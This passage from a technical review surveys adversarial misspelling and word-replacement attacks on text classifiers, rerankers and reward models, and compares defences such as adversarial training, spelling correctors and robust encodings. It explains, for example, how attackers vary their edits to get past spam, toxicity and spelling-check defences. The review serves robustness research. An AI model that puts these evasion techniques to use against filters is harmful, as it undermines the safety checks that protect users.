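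Li and colleagues present these words as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type. The cloud doesn't show how much of the concentration comes from the ranking, because words like "bad" are common in negative reviews and even an attack that picked words at random would often edit them. A better test would compare how often the attack edits each word with how often the word occurs in the reviews.

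The important words also depend on the task. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that the three whole-word replacement attacks it compared all tended to replace proper nouns and abbreviations. A collection that covers several tasks will therefore contain a wider variety of edited words than one limited to film reviews.

When an attack edits many words, ranking them narrows the choice less. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran twelve attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers and collected 1.5 million successful examples. In its successful examples, DeepWordBug changed about 20% of the words on average. That is eight words in a 40-word text, and few texts of that length contain eight words that indicate the label as strongly as "awful" does.

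Repetition is useful for some purposes. If a classifier depends heavily on "awful", a tester needs to know whether misspelling it changes the classification. But the tester probably learns less from the hundredth misspelling of "awful" than from the first misspelling of another word.

### When the best edit always wins

Picking the highest-scoring edit can reduce variety even if several edits work almost equally well. Suppose an attack tries four misspellings of "worst" in a negative review, with the following effects. (The numbers are invented.)

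| Candidate | Edit type | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| wo rst | Added space | 20 points |
| w0rst | Look-alike symbol | 19 points |
| wost | Deletion | 18 points |
| wrost | Swap | 15 points |

An attack that keeps only the best candidate will always choose the added space, even though the look-alike symbol is only one point worse. If other words show the same pattern, nearly all the examples will contain added spaces. The entropy of the edit types will then be close to zero, compared with 2 bits for an even mix of the four types.

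TextBugger selects edits this way, and the edits it selected for film reviews differed between commercial services. Added spaces were the most common edit against Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS. Against IBM Watson and fastText, a text classifier from Facebook, most edits replaced a character with a look-alike or a neighbour on the keyboard. These replacements were also the most common edit against all five toxicity detectors in the study, including Perspective.

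Li and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to have learned an embedding for "terrib1e" than for an ordinary typo, which is common enough to appear in training text. This explanation fits the results for Watson and fastText, but it doesn't explain why added spaces did better against Azure and AWS. Li and colleagues could not see how those services processed text.

TextBugger's limits on word length also affect the mix of edits. Only five-letter words, such as "awful" and "worst", qualify for all its character edits. "Terrible" is too long for an added space, and "bad" is too short for a swap. But these limits were the same for every service, so they can't by themselves explain why the most common edit varied between them.

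TextBugger also used several types of edit besides the most common one. In one review, it made six changes of four types, including "aw ful", "literaly" and "fo0lish", and the model's answer went from 99.8% negative to 81.0% positive. The preferred edit depends on the target, so examples from one service are likely to be less varied than examples from several services combined.

### What recognisable traces show

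If an attack produces similar examples, a classifier should be able to learn what they have in common. Xie and colleagues tested this on eleven attacks against the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They trained simple classifiers to tell whether an attack changed words or characters, based on either BERT's representation of the altered text or statistics about activity inside the attacked model.

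The classifiers were right 75% of the time, averaged equally over both classes, where guessing would give 50%. Xie and colleagues also found that the altered words tend to be rare in ordinary text, a pattern a classifier can recognise. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts from a similar idea, that attacks push a text away from the region where normal text lies.

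Xie and colleagues mislabelled two of the attacks. They define attacks that edit both characters and words as character-level, but their table lists TextBugger, which does both, as word-level. It also lists the attack by Pruthi and colleagues as word-level, although that attack edits only characters. Correcting both labels would change the division from eight word-level and three character-level attacks to six and five. The 75% therefore measures how well the classifiers reproduced a partly wrong division, and the result might be higher or lower with the correct labels.

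The traces also varied with the texts. When Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, accuracy fell to 54–63% with BERT's representation and 50–55% with the statistics from the attacked model. If every attack left strong, consistent traces, the classifiers should have done better on new datasets.

Some of the signal a classifier uses may come from how the attack software formats text. In one altered film review, "Vile and tacky" became "Hateful and dorky", but "Ghost Ship" also lost its capitals and the space before the full stop disappeared. A classifier could learn to detect these formatting changes without learning anything about the edits themselves.

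Asthana and colleagues set a harder task on their larger collection, in which classifiers had to identify the exact attack or label the text as clean. They treated two versions of TextBugger as one, which left eleven attacks and twelve possible answers. Guessing would be right about 8% of the time, and their best classifiers averaged 66.7% accuracy.

This score shows that attacks that replace whole words also leave traces. Six of the eleven attacks only replace whole words. If a classifier recognised clean text and the other five attacks perfectly but couldn't tell these six apart, its balanced accuracy would be at most (6 + 1) / 12, or 58%. On the two datasets where one of the six had no successes, the maximum would be 64%. The classifiers did better than this on average, so they must have picked up differences between the word-replacing attacks.

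However, recognisable examples need not be similar to one another. Almost any misspelling shows that someone edited characters, so a collection could be easy to recognise even if it included every edit type, changed thousands of words and exploited several weaknesses. Conversely, an attack that always changed "film" to "firm" would be very narrow, but might not stand out because "firm" is an ordinary word. Attack identification therefore shows that examples from one source share some detectable feature, but not how much they differ in other ways or whether they exploit the same weakness.

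### Broad families can still give narrow samples

A family that covers every small edit avoids the limits of a narrow rule, but which edits end up in the collection still depends on the search. About 80% of HotFlip's edits, for example, were substitutions. Charmer can reach any string within its edit limit but returns one adversarial example per text, so its output could be much narrower than the family it searches.

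Conversely, different strings and tokens may lead to the same fault. In the "assembly" example from *LiteToken*, adding an "s" produces the token "sembly", and so does putting a full stop before the word, which gives ".as" and "sembly". This token is rare and may confuse a model. If it causes the error in both cases, the two edits expose a single weakness.

A model may also treat different token sequences in much the same way. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) studied this in OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose developers published versions from different stages of training. They gave it programming problems split into unusual tokens, without changing the text, and measured how far its internal state shifted from the one the usual tokens produced. This shift decreased during training in the early and middle layers but grew in the last.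 Typos produced a similar pattern.

However, the differences never disappeared, and they affected the answers. Jain and colleagues ran the trained model on several tokenisations of each problem and counted the problem as solved if any run was correct. The model solved more problems as the number of tokenisations increased, including some that it solved only with this method. Different tokenisations can therefore lead to different successes and presumably different failures.

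The number of tokens changed is also a poor guide to an edit's effect. Tao and colleagues found that when character and word edits changed the same number of tokens, word edits moved the model's representation of the text about three times as far.

Attacks that replace whole words can also produce similar examples. The three word-replacing attacks in the 2026 study all favoured names and abbreviations, though they used different search methods. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) describes an attack that changes one word per text. The attack succeeded on at least 73% of texts in all eight tests, and in four of them it beat the best attack that could change several words. An attack can therefore succeed often under a very restrictive rule, whether it changes words or characters.

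Different attacks may also succeed on the same texts. Asthana and colleagues report that it was not uncommon for all twelve of their attacks to succeed on the same news-site comment. This is only weak evidence of a shared weakness, because each attack succeeded on 62–99% of comments, and all twelve would succeed together on about 5% even if their successes were independent.

On long film reviews, by contrast, more than three attacks rarely succeeded on the same text. The published counts imply that, across the three target models, some attacks were tried about 14,000 times on these reviews and others about 44,000 times, so many reviews were probably not tested with all twelve attacks. That alone would lower the overlap, so the result may not show that the attacks complement each other.

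### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to divide the collection among several families, for example 200 examples each from swaps, deletions, added spaces, look-alike symbols and sound-alike spellings. But against a word-level model, most of these produce the same unknown token, so the tester should check the token sequences to confirm that the mix is varied. Families also differ in their constraints and success rates, so filling equal shares may take many more attempts for some than for others. Tao and colleagues found that training on a mix of character, word and keyboard noise slowed the damage from character noise as much as training on character noise alone.

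An attacker can also change the mix of edits. Li and colleagues suggest adapting it to the target, for instance by using more swaps against Perspective, because a spelling corrector fixed fewer than 40% of swaps in toxic comments. They also suggest changing the attack's settings often, so that a defence trained on old examples is less useful.

**Sampling instead of taking the maximum.** An attack can choose at random among the edits that work, with better edits more likely. One way is to choose edit i with probability

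p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the fall in confidence and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. A very low T nearly always selects the best edit, and a very high one makes all edits almost equally likely. For the four misspellings of "worst", a temperature of 2 points gives the added space a probability of 49%, the look-alike 29%, the deletion 18% and the swap 4%. The entropy rises from 0 to 1.65 bits, while the average fall in confidence drops only from 20 to 19.1 points.

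Varying the edit type hurts an attack more when one edit is much better than the rest, because a weaker edit may force the attack to change another word. Li and colleagues think this is why DeepWordBug, which picks its edit types at random, has to change more words than TextBugger. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they fixed DeepWordBug's share of changed words at 10%.

Collecting several successes per text also takes more queries. If 5% of candidates succeed, finding one takes 20 queries on average and finding ten takes 200. An alternative is to train a network to write adversarial texts and draw many samples from it, as Ren and colleagues did. But sampling for variety alone can produce weaker examples. When they left out the part of the training that targets the classifier, the generated reviews were more often neutral and the classifier was less confident in its wrong answers.

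A tester can limit how often the same word, edit type or token sequence appears. Suppose an attack finds 1,000 examples, of which 300 edit "bad", 200 edit "awful", 100 edit "worst", and no other word accounts for more than 50. A cap of 50 per word would remove 450 examples and leave 550. To get back to 1,000, the tester would have to attack more texts or accept edits to less important words, even though those edits are less likely to succeed.

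The cap should apply to whatever the tester wants to vary. A cap on identical strings would remove almost nothing, since "baad" and "bda" are different strings. In a word-level model, a cap on token sequences would catch both. A cap also makes the collection less representative of real attacks, because an attacker has no reason to stop misspelling "bad" if it keeps working.

The best measurement of a similar remedy comes from Ahn and colleagues' 2025 attack on CLIP. They chose the training captions that added the most entropy, which made the final set more varied without lowering the success rate. But they had several successful candidates per image, and the attack rewrote words, so character attacks may not get the same benefit.

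Alsmadi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers had hardly explored attacks that combine several levels, such as characters, words and sentences, and that these attacks are typically more complex and take more computation. A benchmark can also use separate attacks at different levels, as *destroR* does by replacing words, paraphrasing sentences, and translating them into another language and back. A paraphrase may show that a model depends on word order, which no misspelling would reveal.

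Even at the level of words, a wider search changes more of the text and requires more queries. In the 2026 study of word-replacing attacks, an evolutionary search reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 91.6% to 56.9%, while BAE, an attack that uses a language model to suggest replacements, reduced it only to 73.9%. But the evolutionary search changed 13.1% of the words, compared with 6.7% for BAE, and made about 204 queries per text, compared with 114.

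Larger changes are also more likely to alter the meaning. One attack in Asthana and colleagues' collection replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in "the acting is amateurish", which reverses the sentiment. *Robustness in Both Domains* cites a 2023 attack that changed the meaning of 56.5% of the texts it altered, and focuses on character edits for this reason.

Asthana and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 5,581 altered texts from all twelve attacks. Only 51% of the sentiment texts kept their original label, compared with 81% of the abusive ones. This difference may arise because an insult often remains clear after a change that makes a film review ambiguous.

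The rating method also affects the measured rate of label preservation. Even the attack that did best in this test preserved the label only 73.9% of the time, while people in Li and colleagues' study gave the original label to 94.9% of TextBugger's texts. Asthana and colleagues used a five-point scale and counted a positive or negative text as changed if the median rating was neutral, whereas Li and colleagues offered only two labels. A tester who mixes levels should therefore set aside time for people to check the labels and use the same rating method for every family.

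## Whether training on one kind of edit protects against others

Adversarial training adds altered texts, with their correct answers, to a model's training data. If all the altered texts come from one family of edits, the model may learn to handle that family and little else. Experiments on translation, classification and ranking mostly support this. Protection carries over well when one family contains another or closely resembles it, and poorly otherwise. Training on a mixture of families protects against more of them, but often protects a little less against each one than training on that family alone.

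### Five kinds of noise in translation

The most complete early experiment is in Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. It tests translation, so its scores are in BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

Belinkov and Bisk altered TED talks in French, German and Czech by swapping inner letters, scrambling the inner letters, scrambling whole words, or adding keyboard typos or natural errors, then translated the talks into English. The recorded natural errors covered only 40–51% of the words in the test texts, while the other edits changed nearly every word that was long enough.

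Their main model builds its representation of each word from the word's characters. They trained one version on clean text and others on altered copies of the same text. The table shows BLEU scores for French, with a row for each version and a column for each test.

| Trained on | Clean | Swaps | Inner scrambles | Full scrambles | Typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
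| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Inner scrambles | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Full scrambles | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| Full scrambles, typos and natural errors | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

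The version trained on typos handled typos about as well as clean text. It scored 10.56 on swaps, about the same as the version trained only on clean text, and 1.08 on fully scrambled words. Training on swaps even lowered the score on typos, from 8.26 to 4.85, and it also made the German and Czech models worse at typos.

Belinkov and Bisk made the mixture in the bottom row by picking one of three kinds of noise at random for each sentence. The model trained on it had the best average score, 35.70, though it was not the best on any single kind of noise. That average includes the clean test and three tests that only reorder letters, so it favours models that handle reordering well. A model trained on a mixture of only scrambles and typos averaged 35.51. Adding natural errors to that mixture raised the score on natural errors from 18.71 to 31.77 and lowered the score on every other test by two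 to three points. Which mixture is better therefore depends on how many natural errors users make.

### Why scrambling protects against swaps

Among the edits that reorder letters, protection was mostly one-way. The version trained on full scrambles scored 39.46 on swaps, but the version trained on swaps scored only 2.72 on full scrambles. Training on scrambles covers swaps because a scramble can produce any order of the letters, including every order that a swap produces.

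Similarity between the edits used in training and testing also helps. The version trained on swaps scored 33.64 on inner scrambles, though most inner scrambles of long words are not swaps. In short words, the two kinds of edit are nearly the same. For example, the only way to rearrange the inner letters of a four-letter word is to swap them.

Belinkov and Bisk looked for the mechanism in the model's filters, each of which combines six neighbouring characters. After training on full scrambles, a filter's weights were nearly equal across the six positions, so it roughly added up the letters and ignored their order. The weights varied much more after training on typos or natural errors. Training on the mixture produced an intermediate amount of variation, and they speculate that different filters had learned to handle different kinds of noise.

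They also built a model that ignores letter order by representing each word as the average of its letters' embeddings. Its French score was 34.26 whether or not the words were scrambled, but 4.27 with typos. A model designed to withstand one kind of edit can evidently still fail on another, just as a model trained on one kind can.

This simpler model scored between 24 and 31 on the three French tests when its training data included typos and natural errors. When Belinkov and Bisk added scrambled sentences to the mixture, it scored about 3 on all three. A scrambled sentence is the same as a clean one to this model, so adding some should have done no harm. The low scores look more like the result of a failed training run than an effect of the more varied training data.

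### From simple edits to natural errors

Training on rule-made noise did little to prepare Belinkov and Bisk's models for natural noise. On natural French errors, the model trained on clean text scored 17.42, and the best model trained only on rule-made noise scored 18.71. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand and found that 34% spelled the word as it sounds and 32% left out letters. None of their four rules directly produces either kind of error.

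Training on natural errors worked much better, with a score of 36.00, but that figure probably overstates what the model learned about misspelling in general. The training and test errors came from the same list, which had an average of 2.7 misspellings for each French word it covered, so the model could learn many of them individually.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They used the same collection of talks and a newer type of network that also read characters. During training they left 60% of the words clean and applied each of four edits (deletion, insertion, substitution and swap) to a different 10%. They chose the edits afresh on each pass through the data, so the model saw many versions of each sentence.

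The test texts contained as many natural errors as the lists allowed, about 39% of the words in German. Training with all four edits raised the German BLEU score on these texts from 12.49 to 23.34. This recovered half of the drop caused by the errors, even though the training data contained no natural errors. The gain was smaller in French, from 11.48 to 19.43, and in Czech, from 16.64 to 18.91.

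Training on only one type of edit helped much less than training on the mixture, with German scores ranging from 11.99 to 17.39. But each of those models had noise in 10% of its training words, against 40% for the mixture, so the mixture had more noise as well as more variety. A further experiment, which left one type out of the mixture at a time, helps to separate the effects of amount and variety.

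| Type of edit | BLEU with this type alone | BLEU with the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

The choice of edits matters a great deal, not just the amount of noise. Leaving out any one type presumably reduces the noise to 30% of words, but the four scores in the right-hand column still differ. Leaving out deletions lowered the score by 8.38 points, while leaving out swaps lowered it by 0.27. The mixture without deletions even did worse than deletions alone, which had a third as much noise.

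It is harder to tell whether variety itself helps. Training on substitutions alone slightly lowered the score, yet removing them from the mixture lowered it by 3.11 points. The loss of noise can hardly explain that drop, because removing swaps took out just as much noise and barely lowered the score. Substitutions seem to help when combined with other edits. Training a model on text with deletions in 40% of the words would be an obvious check, but Karpukhin and colleagues report no such model.

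These results may also explain why Belinkov and Bisk had so little success with rule-generated noise. Their rules included no deletions or insertions, the two most useful types of edit in these results. Karpukhin and colleagues think these edits help because they change the distances between letters, which forces the network to rely less on exact positions. A simpler explanation, at least for deletions, is that people often leave letters out.

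The benefit depends on how many errors the text contains. When about 10% of the German words had errors, training on the mixture raised the score from 27.93 to 31.32, but when 2.4% did, the gain was only 0.22. Reddit posts showed no clear benefit, as the score fell by 0.5 points from English to French and rose by 0.5 from French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts don't contain especially many spelling mistakes. The difficulty comes more from slang, new names and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which is several edits away from the full word.

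More recent models cope better with typos in the first place. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate lowered the scores of small models in Google's Gemma family by 9.9% and of large ones by 3.7%. Karpukhin and colleagues' German model, when trained on clean text, lost 18% of its score with errors in about 10% of the words. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

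### Classifiers tested on the attack they trained on

Attack papers often include a short experiment in which the researchers train a classifier on their own adversarial examples and attack it again. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with HotFlip, using the news classifier from their main experiments.

| Altered texts in training | Error on clean text | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
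| Random substitutions | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's examples raised accuracy under attack from about 2% to 28% and slightly improved accuracy on clean text, but the attack still succeeded more than two times out of three. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness mainly to training on a weaker attack than the one used in the test. To save time, they made all the substitutions in a training text at once from a single gradient, while the test attack used beam search.

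Training on random character substitutions gave almost no protection against HotFlip, even though HotFlip also substitutes characters. Training on the same kind of edit is therefore not always enough, because a model can become robust to typical edits of that kind and still fail on the few that an attacker has searched for.

The experiment covers only substitutions because insertions and deletions take much longer to generate, so the model was never trained on words whose letters had shifted. If HotFlip could also insert and delete characters, it might succeed against the retrained model far more often than 69% of the time.

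TextBugger added 2,000 of its adversarial texts to the training data of three kinds of classifier on three datasets. After retraining, the attack's success rates fell from 80–95% to 11–28%. This looks like much better protection than HotFlip's target gained, but the tests may not be comparable. The lower figures are the share of adversarial texts that the retrained models mislabelled, which suggests that the paper reused existing texts and didn't run the attack again on the new models. An attacker who can query a retrained model would search for edits that still fool it.

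Neither experiment included an attack that was absent from training. A model that has learned to recognize TextBugger's substitution of "0" for "o" may be no better at handling a Cyrillic "о". Or it may have learned to rely less on any single word, which would help against many attacks. The success rate of the training attack could fall in either case.

### Classifiers tested on other attacks

Eger and Benz studied much of this gap using RoBERTa and their catalogue of character attacks. They trained the model on one attack at a time and tested it on all of them. They also trained it on every attack except the one being tested, to imitate a defender facing a new attack. All training sets contained light, medium and heavy versions of the edits. The table shows the average improvement in percentage points of the model's original score.

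| Training data | Parts of speech | Relation between two sentences | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack as in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| All the other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| One other attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on a single attack other than the one used in the test gave almost no protection in two of the three tasks. Training on a mixture of other attacks did better in every task, though still worse than training on the test attack itself. Both kinds of training set had the same range of light and heavy edits, so a larger amount of noise is a less likely explanation for the mixture's advantage here than in the translation experiment. The mixture may do better mainly because it is more likely to contain an attack similar to the one in the test.

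The third task shows much more transfer. But training on altered comments also improved RoBERTa's score on clean comments, so some of the seven points may come from a generally better classifier rather than protection against the edits.

The detailed results for part-of-speech tagging show which attacks are related. Eger and Benz sort the attacks into three groups: those that remove or replace characters or insert symbols, those that scramble words, and sound-alike spellings. Training on one attack in the large first group tended to protect partly against the others in it. At the heaviest setting, training on keyboard typos improved the score by 22 points on typos, 11 on inserted symbols, 9 on removed vowels and 4 on natural errors. Training on full scrambles lowered the score on inserted symbols by 8 points. Training on sound-alike spellings helped almost only with sound-alike spellings.

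Scrambling again gave one-way protection, but much less than in translation. Training on full scrambles improved RoBERTa's score on inner scrambles by about 4 points, compared with 18 for training on inner scrambles. The protection was probably weaker because of RoBERTa's tokeniser. Belinkov and Bisk's network could learn to add up letters in any order, but RoBERTa receives word fragments, which can change each time the letters are rearranged.

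### Transfer in newer studies

Two studies from 2026 focus on transfer. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam detectors on some attacks and tested them on others, using only edits that survive delivery by a real phone network. Robustness carried over almost completely to attacks of the same class, but a substantial gap remained for attacks that change how the text is encoded, such as replacing letters with look-alike symbols.

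This agrees fairly well with Eger and Benz's results. Training on almost any other attack made RoBERTa somewhat better at handling look-alike symbols, but at the medium setting, for example, the gain was 10 points from training on keyboard typos and 18 from training on look-alikes. A misspelling such as "fere" for "free" rearranges familiar letters, while a look-alike introduces a symbol that may be very rare in the model's training data.

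Salman and colleagues therefore combine an adversarially trained model with others that have different architectures and tokenisers. The most robust version flags a message even if only a minority of the models classify it as spam. It also flags more legitimate messages, which is a serious drawback for bank alerts and login codes.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts instead of labelling them. Retrievers and rerankers score how well a passage answers a search query, and reward models score a chatbot's answers. The attacker edits a bad text until it outscores a good one. The edited text doesn't have to be readable, so the attacker has much more freedom than in most of the classification studies.

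They trained models on five kinds of altered text:

- simple edits, which insert, delete and swap characters, and duplicate, delete and swap words;
- token replacements that HotFlip's gradient method selects;
- small changes to the token embeddings, which correspond to no actual text;
- injections, which add an unrelated sentence or, for search models, the query itself;
- paraphrases.

Another version combined all of these except paraphrases. The tests included simple edits, HotFlip replacements, injected sentences and replacements suggested by a language model. No version had trained on the language model's replacements. These are the success rates against a reward model with three billion parameters.

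| Trained on | Simple edits | HotFlip | Language model's replacements | Injected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered texts | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip replacements | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Injections | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
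| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip gave considerable protection against simple edits, but training on simple edits gave less protection against HotFlip. The version trained on the combination beat every specialised version on simple edits and HotFlip, and tied for the best result on injections. It had little protection against the language model's replacements, which still succeeded 97% of the time.

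Success rates understate the improvement, because the attacker could make up to 512 edits and test 256 candidates at each step. Attacks using the language model's replacements took an average of 49 steps against the original reward model and 83 against the combined one. The extra steps would matter to a real attacker with a limited number of queries.

Results were less favourable for the reranker, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Training on injections cut the success rate of injected sentences from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of simple edits rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.2%. The combination was also less robust than each specialised version to the attack that version was trained on. For example, simple edits succeeded 80.8% of the time against the combination and 75.6% against the version trained only on simple edits.

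Tamber and colleagues group character and word edits together as simple edits, so their results can't show whether, for instance, training on swaps protects against deletions. They do show that the problem persists in models built on recent language models.

The same pattern occurs outside text. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested two attacks on malware detectors. Training on the first gave no protection against the second, and training on the second gave no consistent protection against the first.

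### The price of covering several families

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that adding more families of perturbations to training can't always protect a model against all of them. Their examples are lists of numbers, and their experiments use images rather than text.

In the simplified problem, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y most of the time. Each of the d weak features equals y × η, where η is small, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 100 and η = 0.2, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance. But for a positive example, the weak features add up to 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time.

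An attacker may make one of two kinds of change:

- A spread-out change alters every feature by up to 2η, or 0.4. This can shift the sum of the weak features from 20 to −20, but it can't reverse the sign of the strong feature.
- A concentrated change alters the features by a total of 2. This can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak features only from 20 to 18.

A classifier that uses the strong feature resists the spread-out change and fails against the concentrated one. A classifier that uses the weak features has the opposite problem. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can escape this. If R₁ and R₂ are its error rates under the two attacks, then

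(R₁ + R₂) / 2 ≥ 1/2

which is no better than always giving the same answer.

The theorem holds for this artificial problem and doesn't establish that any two families of character edits conflict in this way. Belinkov and Bisk's letter-averaging model has a similar weakness, since it handles scrambled words by ignoring letter order but fails on typos. Their main model, however, learned to handle both when trained on a mixture of three kinds of noise. On each kind, it scored 3.0 to 4.2 BLEU points lower than the version trained on that kind alone, across all three languages. That loss is small compared with the 30 points or more that a French model could lose on a kind of noise it had not seen.

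Tramèr and Boneh found a similar loss of accuracy on real images. They trained models on several kinds of change at once, using either all the altered versions of each image or only the one that misled the model most. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, a model trained only on spread-out changes was 71.0% accurate against them, and one trained only on concentrated changes was 66.2% accurate against those. The best model trained on both was 61.1% accurate when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each image, but it could have reached 66.2% if learning to resist one kind had not weakened its resistance to the other.

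Noise training can also reduce accuracy on clean text, by amounts that vary widely. In French, training on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture lowered the clean-text score by 5.6 BLEU points, and training on natural errors alone lowered it by 13.8. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the words unaltered, and their clean-text scores changed by less than one point. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models on instructions with character, word and sentence edits. The models became more robust, but usually solved about 1–3% fewer of the unaltered tasks than models trained on clean instructions.

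An attacker can also combine kinds of change within one input. Tramèr and Boneh trained an image model on spread-out noise and on small rotations and shifts. It was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one of the two, and 56.0% when the attacker could blend weaker versions of both. A spammer could likewise swap letters in one word and use a look-alike symbol in the next. Belinkov and Bisk used only one kind of noise per sentence, in both training and testing, so the good average of their model trained on mixed noise doesn't show how it would perform on such a text.

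## Spelling correction and guarantees over all small edits

A developer can also leave the classifier unchanged and correct the text before it reaches the classifier, most obviously with a spelling checker. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think character attacks have received less attention partly because people believe they are easy to defend against.

Li and colleagues tested a context-aware spelling checker from Microsoft Azure against TextBugger. The attack's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective, from 61.8% to 14.8% against a toxicity classifier from IBM, and from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's sentiment service on long film reviews. The checker therefore stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks on IBM's classifier, but only two-fifths of those on Perspective.

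The checker's success also depended on the type of edit. Added spaces were the easiest to repair in film reviews, while deletions were the easiest in toxic comments. The checker reversed fewer than 10% of whole-word replacements, as expected, since those words are spelt correctly. Some of the surviving attacks were not misspellings, so the test probably understates how well the checker works against character edits alone. However, Li and colleagues seem to have made the adversarial texts without the checker in place. An attacker who expects a checker can look for misspellings that it misses or "corrects" to the wrong word.

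### Recognising words before classification

Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger corrector, a small neural network that guesses the intended word from its letters and its neighbours. It works as follows:

1. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between. The order of the inner letters is lost, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same description.
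2. It reads these descriptions along the sentence in both directions and predicts each word from a vocabulary of 10,000.
3. If it decides that a word is outside this vocabulary, it has a fallback. One version passes the word on unchanged, another asks a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and a third puts in the neutral word "a".
4. The classifier reads the corrected sentence.

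They trained the network on film reviews with random swaps, deletions, insertions and keyboard typos. Then they attacked a BERT sentiment classifier by trying every possible edit to a review, one at a time, until the classifier's answer changed. The edits had to follow the constraints described earlier, such as changing only inner letters. The table shows the percentage of reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly.

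| Defence | No attack | Swap | Deletion | Insertion | Keyboard typo | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 45.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary spelling checker | 89.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 67.0 |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3 | 89.1 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 75.0 |

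With the neutral word as the fallback, swaps had no effect, because swapping two inner letters does not change the word's description in the first step.

Without a defence, an attacker who can use all four types of edit (last column) does hardly better than one who only inserts letters. Against the ordinary spelling checker, the same attacker lowers accuracy to 67.0%, six points below the accuracy under the most damaging single type. If Pruthi and colleagues used the same reviews in every column, different edits got past the checker on different reviews. A tester who tried only deletions would have overestimated the checker's protection.

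The most accurate corrector was less robust than a less accurate one. In a separate test that misspelt nearly every longer word, the version with the second network got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version with the neutral word. Yet the neutral-word version did better against attacks that could use all four types. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity. To measure it, they alter one word in every permitted way, count the different inputs that reach the classifier, and divide by the number of alterations. Lower sensitivity gives an attacker fewer different inputs with which to fool the classifier. For models that read characters or word pieces, sensitivity was 11.3% with the neutral word, 14.7% with the second network and 30.3% when unrecognised words passed through unchanged. The measure is close to a count of distinct token sequences, but it is used to assess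 a defence rather than an attack.

Using the neutral word lowers accuracy when there is no attack, because the network also replaces correctly spelt names that it doesn't know. In a test on 200 unattacked pairs of sentences, BERT's accuracy at deciding whether the two meant the same fell from 89% to 84%.

### One code for many spellings

Pruthi and colleagues allowed one or two edits per sentence, while *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allowed one in every word. The attacker could insert, delete or substitute a lowercase letter or swap two neighbours, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. A short film review has about 10⁹⁷ permitted versions on average under these rules, compared with 5 million under the rules of Pruthi and colleagues. With Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser as the defence, average accuracy over six tasks fell from 78.2% to 35.3% under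 attack, even though the attack tried only a tiny fraction of the permitted versions.

Jones and colleagues' own defence doesn't try to recover the intended word. It gives similar spellings the same code:

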